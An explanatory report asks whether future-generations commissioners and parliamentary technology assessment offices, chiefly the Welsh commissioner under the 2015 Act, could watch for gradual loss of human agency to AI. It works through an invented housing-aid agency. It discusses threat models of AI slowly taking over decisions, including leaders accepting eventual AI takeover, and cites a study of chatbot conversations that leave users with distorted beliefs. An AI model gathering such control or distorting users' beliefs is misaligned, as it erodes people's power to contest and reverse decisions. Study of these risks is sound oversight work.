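# Future-generations commissioners and parliamentary technology assessment offices as overseers of human agency under AI

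## The loss of human agency to AI, and the bodies that might watch for it

Gradual disempowerment is the thesis that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small delegations to artificial intelligence (AI), without a sudden takeover. For example, a bank might let a model approve its loans, a ministry might let one draft its rules, and a newspaper might let one choose its front page, each for good reasons. Together, these delegations may reduce human agency, the ability of people, alone and through their institutions, to make, contest and reverse the decisions that shape their lives. No public body has the job of watching for this loss.

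Some public bodies already look further ahead than a ministry does, or across more departments. Wales has a commissioner for future generations, and Finland has a parliamentary Committee for the Future. The United States Congress had an office that studied new technology until 1995, and several European parliaments still have similar offices. Whether any of these bodies could watch for a loss of human agency to AI depends first on what form that loss might take.

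### How people could lose influence step by step

Six researchers put the argument online in January 2025, and a machine-learning conference published a shorter version that July. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures now serve human interests tolerably well for two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose when they vote or choose what to buy. People also steer them without meaning to, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought. An employer who treats staff badly enough loses them, and a government that ruins its taxpayers and soldiers soon loses its revenue and its army. This unintended influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a large society without it.

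AI could remove the leverage people have because their labour is needed. If machines do the work more cheaply, firms and governments depend less on anyone's goodwill. A state that lives mainly on taxes on AI profits has little reason to keep its citizens well represented, and strikes no longer threaten it. Citizens would still have the vote, but officials who do not need their labour, and who rely on AI systems to write and interpret the law, would have weaker reasons to act on the vote and perhaps weaker means.

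People would let this happen mostly because nobody decides on the change as a whole. Each replacement of a person by AI, taken alone, looks like ordinary good management. A company that keeps a person in every decision spends more and moves more slowly than a rival that does not, and Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist the change to lose out to those who embrace it. Ministries and armies face the same pressure.

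The losses then reinforce one another. If a government tries to protect human work by law, companies that profit from replacing workers have the money and motive to lobby against the law and shape public opinion, and each success brings them more money for the next attempt. Meanwhile, AI systems write more of what people read and watch, which changes the culture that resistance would have to come from. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, and they class that result as an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

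This chain does not require AI systems to disobey, misunderstand their instructions, revolt or collude, according to *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a sympathetic commentary. Making each system do what its designers intend, the usual aim of AI safety research, would therefore not be enough to prevent the outcome.

### Why critics doubt it, and what the authors answer

Critics tend to accept the early steps of the argument and doubt the last. The economist Tyler Cowen, whose response appears at length in the same commentary, doubts that AI systems would ever unite against people. He expects Chinese and American systems to compete, much as rich people and rival states do now, and thinks "checks and balances forever" is the more likely result. This is a good answer to the fear of a machine cartel, but a weaker one to Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that competition itself drives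 the loss of human agency. A rival firm can make a slow human committee too expensive to keep without colluding with anyone.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes that a sceptical reader of the paper published online, raises more damaging objections. The critic argues that people will still own the capital, so when wages vanish the income will go to human owners, and governments can tax whatever the machines earn. People will still choose which films and ideas to consume, and governments can still regulate companies. Anyone in high office can ask a truthful AI adviser whether the present course ends badly, and only a few dozen people, in a few countries and companies, would need to agree on a different one. Because the process is slow, societies could also study it as it unfolds and use better AI to correct it. The critic grants that most people might lose power to a small elite,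 but guesses that everyone losing it, even though researchers have solved the technical problem of alignment, is about one tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

In *Also very rough response*, Kulveit answers that people can keep formal power after losing real power. British officials do a great deal in the name of the king, who has almost no say in it. Kulveit expects an AI system working for a government department to serve the department's interests, and the human nominally in charge to end up signing what it prepares. He thinks ownership protects people less than it seems to, since property rights and taxes both depend on a state to enforce them. He also doubts that consumers can discipline a culture that shapes their tastes. A co-author adds that leaders may knowingly accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for their own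 time and their AI takes over afterwards. Each such bargain pressures rivals to make one too.

The royal example also counts against the thesis. Another participant in that exchange objected that English kings did not lose their power imperceptibly, since Charles I was executed and James II lost his throne. That history looks more like a violent takeover, which the thesis does not require.

Voters might also resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes the danger worse, and leave out the mobilisation and conflict he would expect AI to provoke. Kulveit and colleagues do explain why people might fail to notice and organise, arguing that pressure in one domain undermines the defences in the others, but Jedlička is right that they give resistance little room. No evidence can settle the matter yet, since nobody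 has observed a society in the disputed condition. The objection also matters for institutions, because opposition can start only once someone notices, and small delegations to AI in separate offices are hard to notice.

The case for an overseer survives most of this dispute because it does not depend on the extreme form of the thesis. The critic finds the mechanism much more convincing as an account of how most people could lose influence while the owners of capital and the controllers of AI keep theirs. For a citizen who wants a decision explained or reversed, that outcome differs very little from the extreme one. Specialists also worry about this concentration of power. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts to assess 24 risks in three rounds late in 2025, and power centralisation ranked among the five most severe.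 The panel gave it more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic results within five years even if organisations adopt pragmatic safeguards. These figures are averages of opinion, on a severity scale drawn from existing work on AI harms, so they reflect how worried the experts are and are weak evidence of how often such harms occur.

An overseer also needs to know what does not count as a loss of human agency. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines people as permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it, so dependence or temporary delegation does not qualify. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in everyday chatbot use, does not treat deferring to a machine as a harm in itself. Much depends on whether the person ends up with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgements that are not really their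 own. People have always delegated to accountants, civil servants and committees while keeping the power to change the terms, and an overseer would have to watch whether they keep that power when they delegate to AI.

### A risk that belongs to nobody

Public oversight mostly starts from a particular object or event. A product regulator needs a faulty product, an accident investigator needs an accident, and a court needs someone who may have broken the law. An auditor asks whether a department spent its money well. All of them could find nothing wrong while people lose agency to AI. For example, a housing-aid agency might let software sort its applications one year and refuse them the next. The software may be accurate, the contract lawful and the savings real, but the agency may also have lost the staff who knew how to judge a case and overrule a machine, and no one's accounts would record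 that loss.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that decisions to delegate to AI can each be reasonable while their combined effect weakens the institutions through which people challenge decisions. This harm is hard to oversee because it arises only from the decisions taken together, and every existing authority examines them separately.

Risks like this can last a long time. Saeri and colleagues observe that even well-understood risks can persist when responsibility is diffuse or when the people responsible do not bear the harm. They divide responsibility into capability (who can act), obligation (who should act) and causal influence (whose failure to act allows the harm). Across all the risks on their list, the experts assigned the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and judged AI users and the public the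 most vulnerable.

"Loss of human agency and autonomy" is one of the 24 risks, and it fits the threefold division badly. A public body that delegates decisions to AI has causal influence over only its own small share of the overall loss. The developer can change the system but has no say in how heavily a housing office relies on it. The obligation falls on government as a whole, so in practice each ministry bears only a little of it.

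Politicians have few reasons to look for losses of human agency. On the standard account of short-sighted policy, decision-makers attend to minor problems that are easy to see and neglect serious ones that are not. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that this short-sightedness is the main mechanism by which gradual disempowerment would come about once AI matches human abilities. Each decision that bypasses human judgement then leaves institutions less able to exercise it the next time, so the neglect becomes harder to correct the longer it lasts. Any body that watches for this risk will need a remit that covers it and extends across departments, access to information, a right to a reply, and enough permanence to outlast a government that dislikes its reports.

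### Two ways of studying what lies ahead

Technology assessment is one of two kinds of work that forward-looking bodies rely on. It is the study of a technology's likely effects on society, done to inform decisions before those effects become entrenched. An assessor looking at AI in a benefits office would ask who gains, who loses a route of appeal, which skills the staff will forget, and what other designs the office could buy. Timing is the chronic difficulty, because assessors know little about the effects early on, and by the time the effects are clear, contracts and habits stand in the way of change.

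Foresight is the organised study of several possible futures. A foresight study of benefit claims might describe one future in which caseworkers keep the final word, another in which people appeal from one machine to another, and perhaps a third in which a scandal reverses the automation. It would then ask which choices made now hold up in all of them. A forecast would instead estimate a single outcome, such as the share of claims that machines will decide in ten years' time. Foresight suits this risk, whose course Jedlička describes as open.

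Neither method shows what is happening inside a particular agency this month. To find out, someone has to ask the agency and get an answer.

### Four candidates

A future-generations commissioner is a public official who represents future people in government decisions. Wales created its post by law in 2015, and the first commissioner took office in 2016. The commissioner works day to day with the Welsh Government, local councils, health boards and other public bodies that the same law requires to consider the long term.

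A committee for the future is a standing committee of members of parliament. It studies long-term questions for the parliament and usually does not handle bills. The Finnish parliament set up the best-known example in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000.

The United States Congress founded its Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995. The office's analysts wrote studies for congressional committees so that legislators could judge technical questions without depending on the executive branch or industry.

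Europe's parliamentary technology assessment offices do similar work for parliaments, from inside them or under contract or mandate. The French office, which dates from 1983, consists of deputies and senators. Britain's, founded in 1989, employs advisers within Parliament, and the German Bundestag has contracted the work out to a research institute since 1990. The offices mainly serve legislators, though some, such as the Rathenau Institute in the Netherlands, also try to inform public debate.

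### Advising, scrutinising and regulating

These bodies differ most in their power over people who don't want to listen to them. Advising means giving information or recommendations to decision-makers, who may ignore them and often don't have to explain why. Scrutinising means examining what a decision-maker has done or plans to do, and calling for an account of it, usually in public. A scrutineer may be able to demand documents or witnesses, and a government may have a duty to reply, but the decision-maker keeps the power to decide. Regulating means applying binding rules, with the power to forbid, order or punish.

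Technology assessment offices, the Welsh commissioner and the Finnish committee all advise, and the commissioner and the committee also do some scrutiny. None of them regulates. If an agency could no longer overrule its own software, an adviser could warn the legislature and a scrutiny body could make the agency explain itself, but only a regulator could order it to hire and train people who can decide cases again. A regulator can act only when somebody has broken a rule, though, and a slow loss of human control spread over many lawful decisions involves very few breaches.

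## Setting out what the overseer must do

An overseer of human agency would have to notice a loss of agency while there is still time to correct it, and get an answer from whoever can correct it. Both jobs are easier to see in the example of a single organization over several years.

### The housing-aid case

The agency is invented, and so are all its figures. It helps people who cannot pay their rent, employs 100 caseworkers and receives 50,000 applications a year. In the first year it buys an AI system that summarises each application, so that a caseworker reads one page where there used to be thirty. The next year the system also ranks the applications by urgency, and caseworkers work down the list. In the third year the system begins to decide them, though a caseworker may change any decision before the letter goes out. The agency does not replace caseworkers who leave, and by the end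 of the fourth year it has 10. Over the same four years the share of the system's decisions that staff change falls from 12 percent to 1 percent. (The agency counts a summary or a ranking as a decision here, since each one steers what the caseworker does next.)

Every step saves money and breaks no law, and applicants hear back sooner.

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report from the research institute RAND, provides terms for what happened, drawn from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how separate choices combine into a collective one. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle an outcome. People lose agency when fewer of them belong to such groups, when AI systems join the groups, or when AI systems control which options reach the people who decide. All three happen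 at the housing agency. The shrinking staff leaves fewer people who could settle a case themselves, automatic decisions let the system settle one without anyone's agreement, and the ranking determines which families a caseworker sees first.

Moon and Boudreaux suggest tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the smallest one is, and who belongs to it. An overseer who took these figures from the agency's written procedures would be misled, because the procedures still let ten caseworkers overturn any decision, but whether they do depends on time, skill and habit.

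### What a low rate of changes can mean

The fall in the override rate from 12 percent to 1 percent is, on its own, weak evidence that the caseworkers have lost control. Leaving aside mistaken overrides, staff change a decision when the system makes a mistake and they catch it. The rate therefore falls if the system makes fewer mistakes or if staff catch fewer of them.

| | Mistakes the system makes | Mistakes staff correct | Mistakes left standing | Share of decisions changed |
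|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 7,500 | 6,000 | 1,500 | 12% |
| Fourth year, if the system has improved | 625 | 500 | 125 | 1% |
| Fourth year, if staff have stopped checking | 7,500 | 500 | 7,000 | 1% |

A manager who looks only at the rate of changes cannot tell the last two rows apart. Knowing the workload helps a little. With 100 caseworkers, each had about two applications per working day. With 10, each would have more than twenty, which leaves around twenty minutes per application and no time for anything else. That might be enough. The forum post *I started with a workplace question*, discussing a survey of people who use AI at work, points out that a brief review can be entirely appropriate for some tasks.

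Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* lists a falling rate of human challenges among the signs that an institution is losing the capacity to contest AI. An overseer should not rely on that sign alone, because people would also challenge an excellent system less often.

Two trials would help distinguish between the explanations. The agency could give a random sample of applications to experienced caseworkers who have not seen the system's answers, and have a senior panel settle the disagreements. In a sample of 400, the improved system would make about 5 mistakes and the unimproved one about 60, so a modest sample would be enough. The agency could also plant wrong decisions in the caseworkers' ordinary queue, hold back the decision letters, and count how many the staff catch. Repeating both trials every year would show whether the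 system or the staff had changed.

Records that are easier to collect would help a little. The software can log how long a caseworker kept a file open and whether they looked at the original documents or only the summary. The agency knows how many refused applicants appeal and how many of them win, though a low number of appeals may only mean that applicants do not know how to appeal. Requiring caseworkers to change a minimum share of decisions would be a poor remedy, because they would meet the quota by altering decisions that were fine. The essay *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

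Even if the system has improved, the ten remaining caseworkers may no longer be able to decide a difficult case without it. *Who's in Charge?* counts the loss of a skill as disempowerment when people need that skill to see their situation accurately or act on their values, but not when, for example, people who use satellite navigation forget how to steer by the stars. A caseworker's sense of whether a landlord's letter is genuine, or which family cannot wait, seems closer to the first kind. The agency could test whether caseworkers can still decide without the system by switching it off for a week on a sample of cases. Moon and Boudreaux likewise advise organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which means keeping people who know how to do it.

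### What evidence there is to work with

Moon and Boudreaux say there are no widely accepted metrics for tracking the erosion of human decision-making. An overseer starting now would have one large study of chatbot users, plans for an index, and a mathematical model of institutions to work from.

The chatbot study has the best data. For *Who's in Charge?*, four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest, from none to severe, for the risk that the user would come away with false beliefs, or hand the AI their moral judgements or their personal decisions and actions. The researchers mostly measured potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what someone went on to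 believe or do. More than 95 percent of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of those given by human raters, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in only 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, which the researchers consider a cautious figure for a popular chatbot, that would still be about 76,000. In 0.048 percent of conversations users seemed to have already adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 percent they seemed to have acted out of keeping with their values, such as by sending a message the AI had drafted and regretting it. The researchers think these figures are probably too low, since people rarely return to a chat to say that its advice went wrong. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships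 and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software.

The researchers rated more than 500,000 older conversations to which users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe risks became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The researchers could not say why, but the kind of people who leave feedback may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. Users gave the risky conversations a thumbs up more often than average, so an overseer who waited for complaints would miss most of them.

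The study covers one company's product and treats each conversation separately, so it cannot be used to track a person over months. It is also of little use for assessing institutions, because the housing agency could hand over all its decisions to AI without affecting the study's figures.

An index might fill that gap. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote both the chatbot study and the original paper on gradual disempowerment, described plans for a Gradual Disempowerment Index in an August 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. His co-author Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting site Metaculus, was working on it with others. They wanted to turn the thesis into concrete questions that experts and experienced forecasters could answer with probabilities.

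Metaculus's Democracy Threat Index shows how that could work. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* describes the index when it had 153 questions, each about a specific event, such as a party keeping an opponent off the ballot in a state election. The index rises when forecasters think such events are more likely. A disempowerment index might include a question on whether, by 2030, some country will issue most of its benefit refusals without a named official.

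In early July 2026, the three indexes listed on Metaculus covered the spread of AI, readiness for human-level AI by 2030, and threats to American democracy, but not disempowerment. Related projects include *Tracking AI Influence*, an unofficial website that collects indicators of AI's role in the economy and culture, and *The AI Power Disparity Index*, a proposal for tracking how power shifts among those who shape AI.

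The delay is unsurprising, because the questions are hard to write. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that one must first define what it means for a group to want something and be unable to get it. He had suggested watching the rate of sexually transmitted disease, then noticed that a steep fall could mean either that people had retreated into virtual lives or that public health had improved. In his words, "good empowerment looks a lot like bad disempowerment". The housing agency's rate of changes is ambiguous in the same way. He also expects people to fight over any measure that matters. If a law guaranteed humans a share of national income, for example, some hybrid of person and machine would claim to be human. Even a good index of forecasts would show what informed people expect for a country as a whole, so an overseer would still have to find out what was happening in housing aid.

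Sahoo considers institutions, imagining a government around 2049 in which AI systems filter the news and favour whatever provokes the strongest reaction. Officials respond to one visible crisis after another, and each response uses up money, investigators and analysts. The housing agency, for example, might move its policy staff onto a winter emergency and never move them back. People who are good at spotting slow problems leave because nobody lets them finish anything. With fewer people able to question the AI's recommendations, the institution delegates more to the AI. Once its capacity falls below some threshold, rebuilding the expertise would cost so much more than relying on the AI that no sensible manager would pay for it.

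The argument rests on a model. Sahoo writes the institution's capacity to contest and change AI recommendations, *C*, as

$$C_{t+1} = C_t\,(1 - \delta D_t - \alpha u_t)$$

where *D* is the share of decisions it makes without human deliberation, and *u* is 1 in a year when its capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. He sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09. An institution that delegates everything and never exercises its own judgement would therefore lose 17 percent of its remaining capacity each year, and have less than half left after four. In his baseline the point of no return comes after 15 to 20 years. With faster erosion it comes after 8 to 12, and with slower erosion after 40 to 50.

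Sahoo concludes that the outcome does not depend on the exact numbers, because every version ends the same way. But the equation, as printed, has no term for hiring or training. Capacity can only fall or stand still, so any run with steady delegation must end near zero. The numbers come from studies of outsourcing, prison privatisation, military contracting and memory, and from experiments on how well people correct AI. He offers no measurements from public agencies that use AI.

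He tests his argument against data only once, using the United States budget. He calculates that inflation-adjusted spending on prevention and long-term planning fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered from the financial crisis. He also gives these sums as 86 and 52 percent of federal spending, which cannot be right, since $150 billion was only about a twentieth of the 2007 budget. Even if the dollar figures are correct, the government's neglect of prevention mostly came before it had much AI to delegate to. The argument is best read as a plausible account of how the loss might happen, with some signs worth checking. For example, an overseer could use payroll records to compare how long experts stay in preventive and emergency jobs.

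### Five tests for a candidate

The housing-aid case and the thin evidence around it suggest five questions for judging whether an existing body has what an overseer would need. A yes to any of them should rest on law or long practice, because an agency that cooperates out of goodwill can stop when the overseer's questions become awkward.

To meet the *remit* test, the body must be allowed to take up the subject without a new law. Otherwise it must wait for a government to legislate for scrutiny of that government's own savings, and the loss at the housing agency took only four years. The remit need not mention AI. A general duty to consider the long term, or to study technology, could cover it if the body may choose its own subjects. A body that works only on request would look at housing aid only when somebody asked, and people may not think to ask until late because the loss is so gradual.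 The body must also be free to examine many decisions together.

*Reach* concerns whom the body may question. The housing agency can explain its staffing, but a ministry may have set the savings target that led to it, and the company that supplied the system may hold the logs. That company may also supply dozens of other agencies and see a pattern that none of them can. The body therefore needs to be able to question local offices, where the caseworkers used to work, and private suppliers as well as ministries. The chatbot study, for example, needed conversations that only Anthropic could provide.

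The *information* test is whether the body can obtain data on who or what decides. It is a separate test because a body may be free to question everyone and still learn very little. The body would want the housing agency's staff numbers for each year, the share of cases that no person examined, the reasons staff gave for changing decisions, and the results of the blind sample and the planted mistakes. A right to see existing documents covers only some of this data, because an agency that has never run such trials has no results to hand over. Applicants' privacy is another obstacle, but not an insurmountable one. The chatbot researchers had models rate the conversations and summarise them in groups, and they report that they viewed no user's data without permission.

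The *reply* test is whether a government or public body has a legal duty to answer a recommendation, usually in public. If the housing agency has this duty, a named person has to explain why ten caseworkers are enough, and journalists, applicants and opposition politicians can challenge the explanation. Otherwise, the agency could ignore a critical report and carry on. But a reply can be empty. Sahoo warns of "legitimacy laundering", in which an institution cites its formal channels for objections as proof of accountability and uses that credit to delegate more, even though almost no objection succeeds. So it matters how often replies lead to changes, as well as how often they arrive.

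*Durability* depends on who can close the overseer or deprive it of money and staff. The housing agency's transformation takes about as long as one parliament, and a risk that builds over decades would outlast many. Someone has to record the figures at the start, because an overseer that arrives in the fourth year finds ten caseworkers and a 1 percent rate of changes with nothing to compare them to. Moon and Boudreaux also advise tracking over time who holds decisive power. Sahoo would give preventive institutions budgets that only a supermajority could alter. Short of that, an overseer is safer if the ministers it criticises do not also appoint its head and set its budget, since a government can leave the top post vacant or halve the money without announcing a closure.

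## Testing a commissioner: what Welsh law allows

The wording of the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 mostly determines whether the Welsh commissioner passes the tests of remit, reach and information. The Act works mainly by placing duties on public bodies, and the commissioner's job is to monitor how they carry out those duties.

### What public bodies must do

In June 2026 the Act applied to 55 bodies, according to *The Well-being of Future Generations Act* (Minnis, 2026), a briefing from the research service of the Senedd, the Welsh Parliament. These bodies include the Welsh ministers, all the local councils and health boards, the national tax authority and the national museum. Eight bodies joined the list in 2024, and the Centre for Digital Public Services, which had surveyed how Welsh public services use AI, left it in March 2026 when the Welsh Government absorbed the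 centre.

Each body must "carry out sustainable development", which means improving the economic, social, environmental and cultural well-being of Wales while working towards seven goals. The goals are a Wales that is prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible, with cohesive communities, a vibrant culture and a thriving Welsh language. As it pursues them, a body must seek to meet present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". This wording closely follows the 1987 Brundtland Report by a United Nations commission.

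Officials call the practical side of this principle the five ways of working. A body must take account of the long term, especially the danger that meeting a short-term need does lasting harm. It must consider how spending on prevention could help, how its objectives affect the goals and other bodies' work, and whether collaborating would get better results. It must also take account of the importance of involving people with an interest in the goals, who should reflect the diversity of the population it serves.

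Each body then writes its own well-being objectives. It must design them to contribute as much as possible to every goal, and publish them with a statement of the steps, money and deadlines involved. It must then take "all reasonable steps" to meet them and report on its progress every year. Ministers have six months after an election to publish theirs, so the government elected in May 2026 has until November. Bodies have a lot of freedom in choosing objectives, so a council could satisfy the duty with ones that never mention software or who decides on applications.

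Ministers also publish 50 national indicators, dating from December 2021, that measure progress towards the goals. Within twelve months of each election they publish a Future Trends Report, and the next is due by May 2027. The report must contain "predictions of likely future trends", which is closer to a forecast than to foresight, but ministers may add any related analysis. The commissioner's staff contribute through Hwb Dyfodol, a network that trains people in foresight, so a study of several possible futures for automated decisions could be included in the report.

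### What the commissioner may do

Ministers appoint the commissioner for seven years, after consulting a Senedd committee, and can dismiss a commissioner who is unfit, or unable or unwilling to do the job. Sophie Howe held the post from 2016 until March 2023, when Derek Walker replaced her. He will serve until 2030. The commissioner has a general duty to act as "a guardian of the ability of future generations to meet their needs", to encourage public bodies to take more account of the long-term effects of what they do, and to monitor whether they are meeting their objectives.

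Much of the work is advice, which the commissioner may give to public bodies and anyone else taking steps towards the goals. The commissioner may also research the goals, the indicators, the sustainable development principle, and anything related to them that affects the well-being of Wales. This power would easily cover a study of how councils use AI, but the councils would not have to cooperate.

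They would have to cooperate with a section 20 review, a formal inquiry into how a public body takes account of the long term. The commissioner may require the body to provide any information the commissioner considers relevant, unless another law prohibits it. The commissioner must publish the findings and send them to ministers. Minnis describes the power to conduct these reviews as the commissioner's strongest. Howe used it twice, first to examine how far the Act had influenced public purchasing and then how the Welsh Government applied the Act internally. In February 2026 Walker told a Senedd committee that he planned to announce the next review after the May election.

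A public body must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation from a review unless, under section 22 of the Act, it is "satisfied that there is good reason for it not to follow the recommendation", either "in particular categories of case or at all", or it "decides on an alternative course of action". On the first ground, a body may disregard all or part of a recommendation, according to the official explanatory notes (*Sections 20 to 22*). Since the body itself judges whether its reason is good, and the alternative does not have to be as effective as the recommendation, a determined council can nearly always avoid following it. However, it must publish its response and give reasons. The duty does not apply to the commissioner's other advice, including the report that each commissioner publishes before an election.

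The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales cannot use a review to overturn a specific decision that a body has already made, and cannot intervene in planning decisions, according to the commissioner's web page *Meet the Commissioner*. The commissioner also does not supervise private companies, because reviews cover only listed public bodies.

### AI law made in London

The Senedd can legislate only on matters that the UK Parliament has not reserved for itself. Senedd Research's *To boldly go* (2024) quotes Jeremy Miles, then the Welsh economy minister, as saying that "AI regulation is a reserved matter". The Learned Society of Wales (2025) agrees, but notes that AI also raises many issues in areas that the Welsh Government controls. *Generative AI* (Debus, 2024), a briefing for the Senedd, lists the protection of personal information, intellectual property and internet services as reserved,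 though the line is not always clear in the governance of data protection. A Senedd report on a UK data bill also lists telecommunications and the sale of goods and services to consumers.

Wales therefore probably could not pass a law requiring every developer to keep logs or open its models to inspection. But a section 20 review does not make law; it examines how a Welsh body has used its own powers, including a council's decision to rely on software. In the Welsh Government's *AI Plan for Wales*, the previous administration accepted that every decision to adopt AI must take account of its impact on future generations. Another Welsh official has already applied existing duties to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Welsh language*, the Welsh Language Commissioner tells organisations that serve the public to test their AI systems in Welsh and be open about how they work, and warns that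 new technology does not excuse them from their language duties.

### Whether a court would enforce the Act

Parents in the Upper Afan Valley were the first people to try to enforce the Act in court. Neath Port Talbot council had decided to close Cymer Afan Comprehensive School, and the parents' lawyers argued that the closure breached the Act because of the harm to the community. The parents asked for judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a public body has acted lawfully. A claimant first needs the court's permission, which requires an arguable case.

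Mrs Justice Lambert refused permission in March 2019. According to the BBC's *Law to protect future generations in Wales 'useless'*, she did not find it arguable that the Act did more than "prescribe a high-level target duty which is deliberately vague, general and aspirational". She added that such a duty applied to a class of people, not to individuals, so judicial review was the wrong way to enforce it. She also found that the closure was "not inconsistent" with the council's published objectives, so the council had complied anyway. The council's barristers had argued both points, according to their chambers, 11KBW (2019). The finding on compliance should worry an overseer as much as the finding on enforcement, because the council had written the objectives itself.

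Rhodri Williams, the campaigners' barrister, told the BBC that the Act was "virtually useless" unless individuals could rely on it to challenge decisions. Howe chose not to intervene. She explained that a ruling at such an early stage would set no precedent and that her resources were limited.

*Future generations law 'lacks teeth and funding'* (Haines, 2025) reports Walker's written evidence to a Senedd committee. Walker wrote that the Act has no specific enforcement mechanisms, leaving only judicial review, which is difficult and costly. He understood that none of the "very few" attempts to use the Act in judicial review had obtained permission to proceed.

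The legal scholars Elen Stokes and Caer Smyth argue in *Hope-Bearing Legislation?* (2024) that critics have generalised too far from these failures. They acknowledge that three High Court judges, in two cases, considered the Act unenforceable through judicial review, but they think enforceability should depend on which duty a claimant relies on. The duty to carry out sustainable development is unusually vague, and the duty to take reasonable steps leaves a body so much latitude that a claimant would have to show something close to absurdity. But the duty to set and publish objectives is definite, since a body has either done so or not. The duty to take account of the five ways of working resembles duties that judges enforce routinely, such as those on environmental impact assessment. If a council never considered the long term, its decision would probably be unlawful.

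This would be a modest win for a claimant. Stokes and Smyth concede that a body may consider a factor and then give it no weight, if doing so is rational. A housing agency could therefore defend itself by showing that it had sincerely considered the long-term effects of automation, even in a few paragraphs. They also suggest that a body's published statement could be used to judge its conduct, so a decision that flagrantly contradicts the steps it set out might be a breach. Nobody has yet won on any of these arguments, but the text they rest on is clear enough that a better-chosen case could succeed.

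A parents' group later won a case against the same council on a more specific duty. The High Court quashed the council's plan to replace three English-medium primary schools with one large one because the council had not assessed the effect on Welsh-medium schools, as Landmark Chambers reported in *High Court quashes plan for new "super-school"*. The judgment, *R (RhAG) v. Neath Port Talbot CBC* (2022), mentions the 2015 Act only as one of several laws that promote the Welsh language. Specific duties do not guarantee a win, though. In 2026 a judge refused permission for a challenge to the closure of a rural primary school in Carmarthenshire, although the claim relied partly on the official code for reorganising schools and on a duty to consider socio-economic disadvantage, according to the barristers' chambers 9 Park Place (2026).

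The Act offers little to someone whose housing application a machine has refused. Smyth told the Senedd committee in June 2025 that individuals have no clear way to see how the Act affects their rights and then hold a body to account. An overseer under this law would have to act on the public's behalf, because people can hardly use it directly.

### Self-government as a need

The Act does not define "needs", so the case for using it to protect human agency depends on how broadly its general words can be read. The best argument for a broad reading relies on the words "ability" and "own". Suppose that in 2060 AI systems house, feed and treat everyone in Wales competently, and nobody can change what the systems do. People would have what they need, but they would have lost the ability to provide it for themselves or to decide what counts as a need. That outcome would not breach a law concerned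 only with how well off future people are, but the Welsh principle protects an ability. A council that can no longer judge a case without its software leaves its successors with less of that ability than it inherited.

The context counts against this reading. The Act lists four kinds of well-being, none of them political, and the Brundtland Report was about development and the environment. A council could reasonably reply that "needs" means homes, health and income. A judge who shared Lambert's view would probably see no reason to choose between the two readings.

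However, the commissioner can open a review on an arguable reading of the Act, without needing a judge to choose between readings. The commissioner's office already treats participation as part of its remit. In *Cymru Can* (2026), a briefing for the new Welsh Government, the office reports that people "are not being consistently involved in decision-making as they should be", and connects this with declining trust in public institutions. Stokes and Smyth expect the meaning of some of the Act's provisions to become clearer as institutions work with them.

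None of the seven goals mentions self-government or the power to contest a decision. The goal of a prosperous Wales includes a skilled population and fair work, which would help a caseworker more than an applicant who wants a refusal reversed. A more equal Wales "enables people to fulfil their potential", and a Wales of vibrant culture encourages them to take part in the arts, sports and recreation. A resilient Wales has the "capacity to adapt to change", but that goal is mostly about ecosystems. Involvement, one of the ways of working, comes closest to human agency, but a council could consult applicants thoroughly about automatic decisions and still leave nobody able to reverse one.

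The indicators probably do not fill the gap, though they reflect some aspects of civic life. According to the commissioner's briefing, the government's 2025 progress report recorded a fall in community cohesion and participation. But ministers laid the current set before the Senedd about a year before the release of ChatGPT, so it is unlikely to count the decisions that public bodies hand to software. Even a survey of whether people feel able to influence local decisions would measure their impressions, not who decides. Ministers may revise the indicators at any time if they first consult the commissioner, who may also recommend changes. Walker has already asked for an indicator on food and diets, and could also ask for one on the share of benefit or housing decisions that a person has examined.

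### Reviewing the housing agency

Suppose the housing-aid agency is a department of a Welsh council. The commissioner could open a review without a complaint or a minister's permission in the third year, when the AI system begins to decide applications. A single review could cover several councils that had bought the same system. The commissioner would have to take account of any findings by the Auditor General for Wales, who also examines how public bodies apply the Act.

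The commissioner would need to link the software to the council's well-being objectives, because recommendations can only concern those objectives and the steps towards them. The link is easy to show if the council lists the system as a step towards preventing homelessness. If the council bought the system simply to save money, it could argue that the purchase falls outside the Act. That argument looks weak, since a body must also explain how it governs itself and pays for its objectives, and Howe's first review dealt with ordinary purchasing, but it could still delay the commissioner by months.

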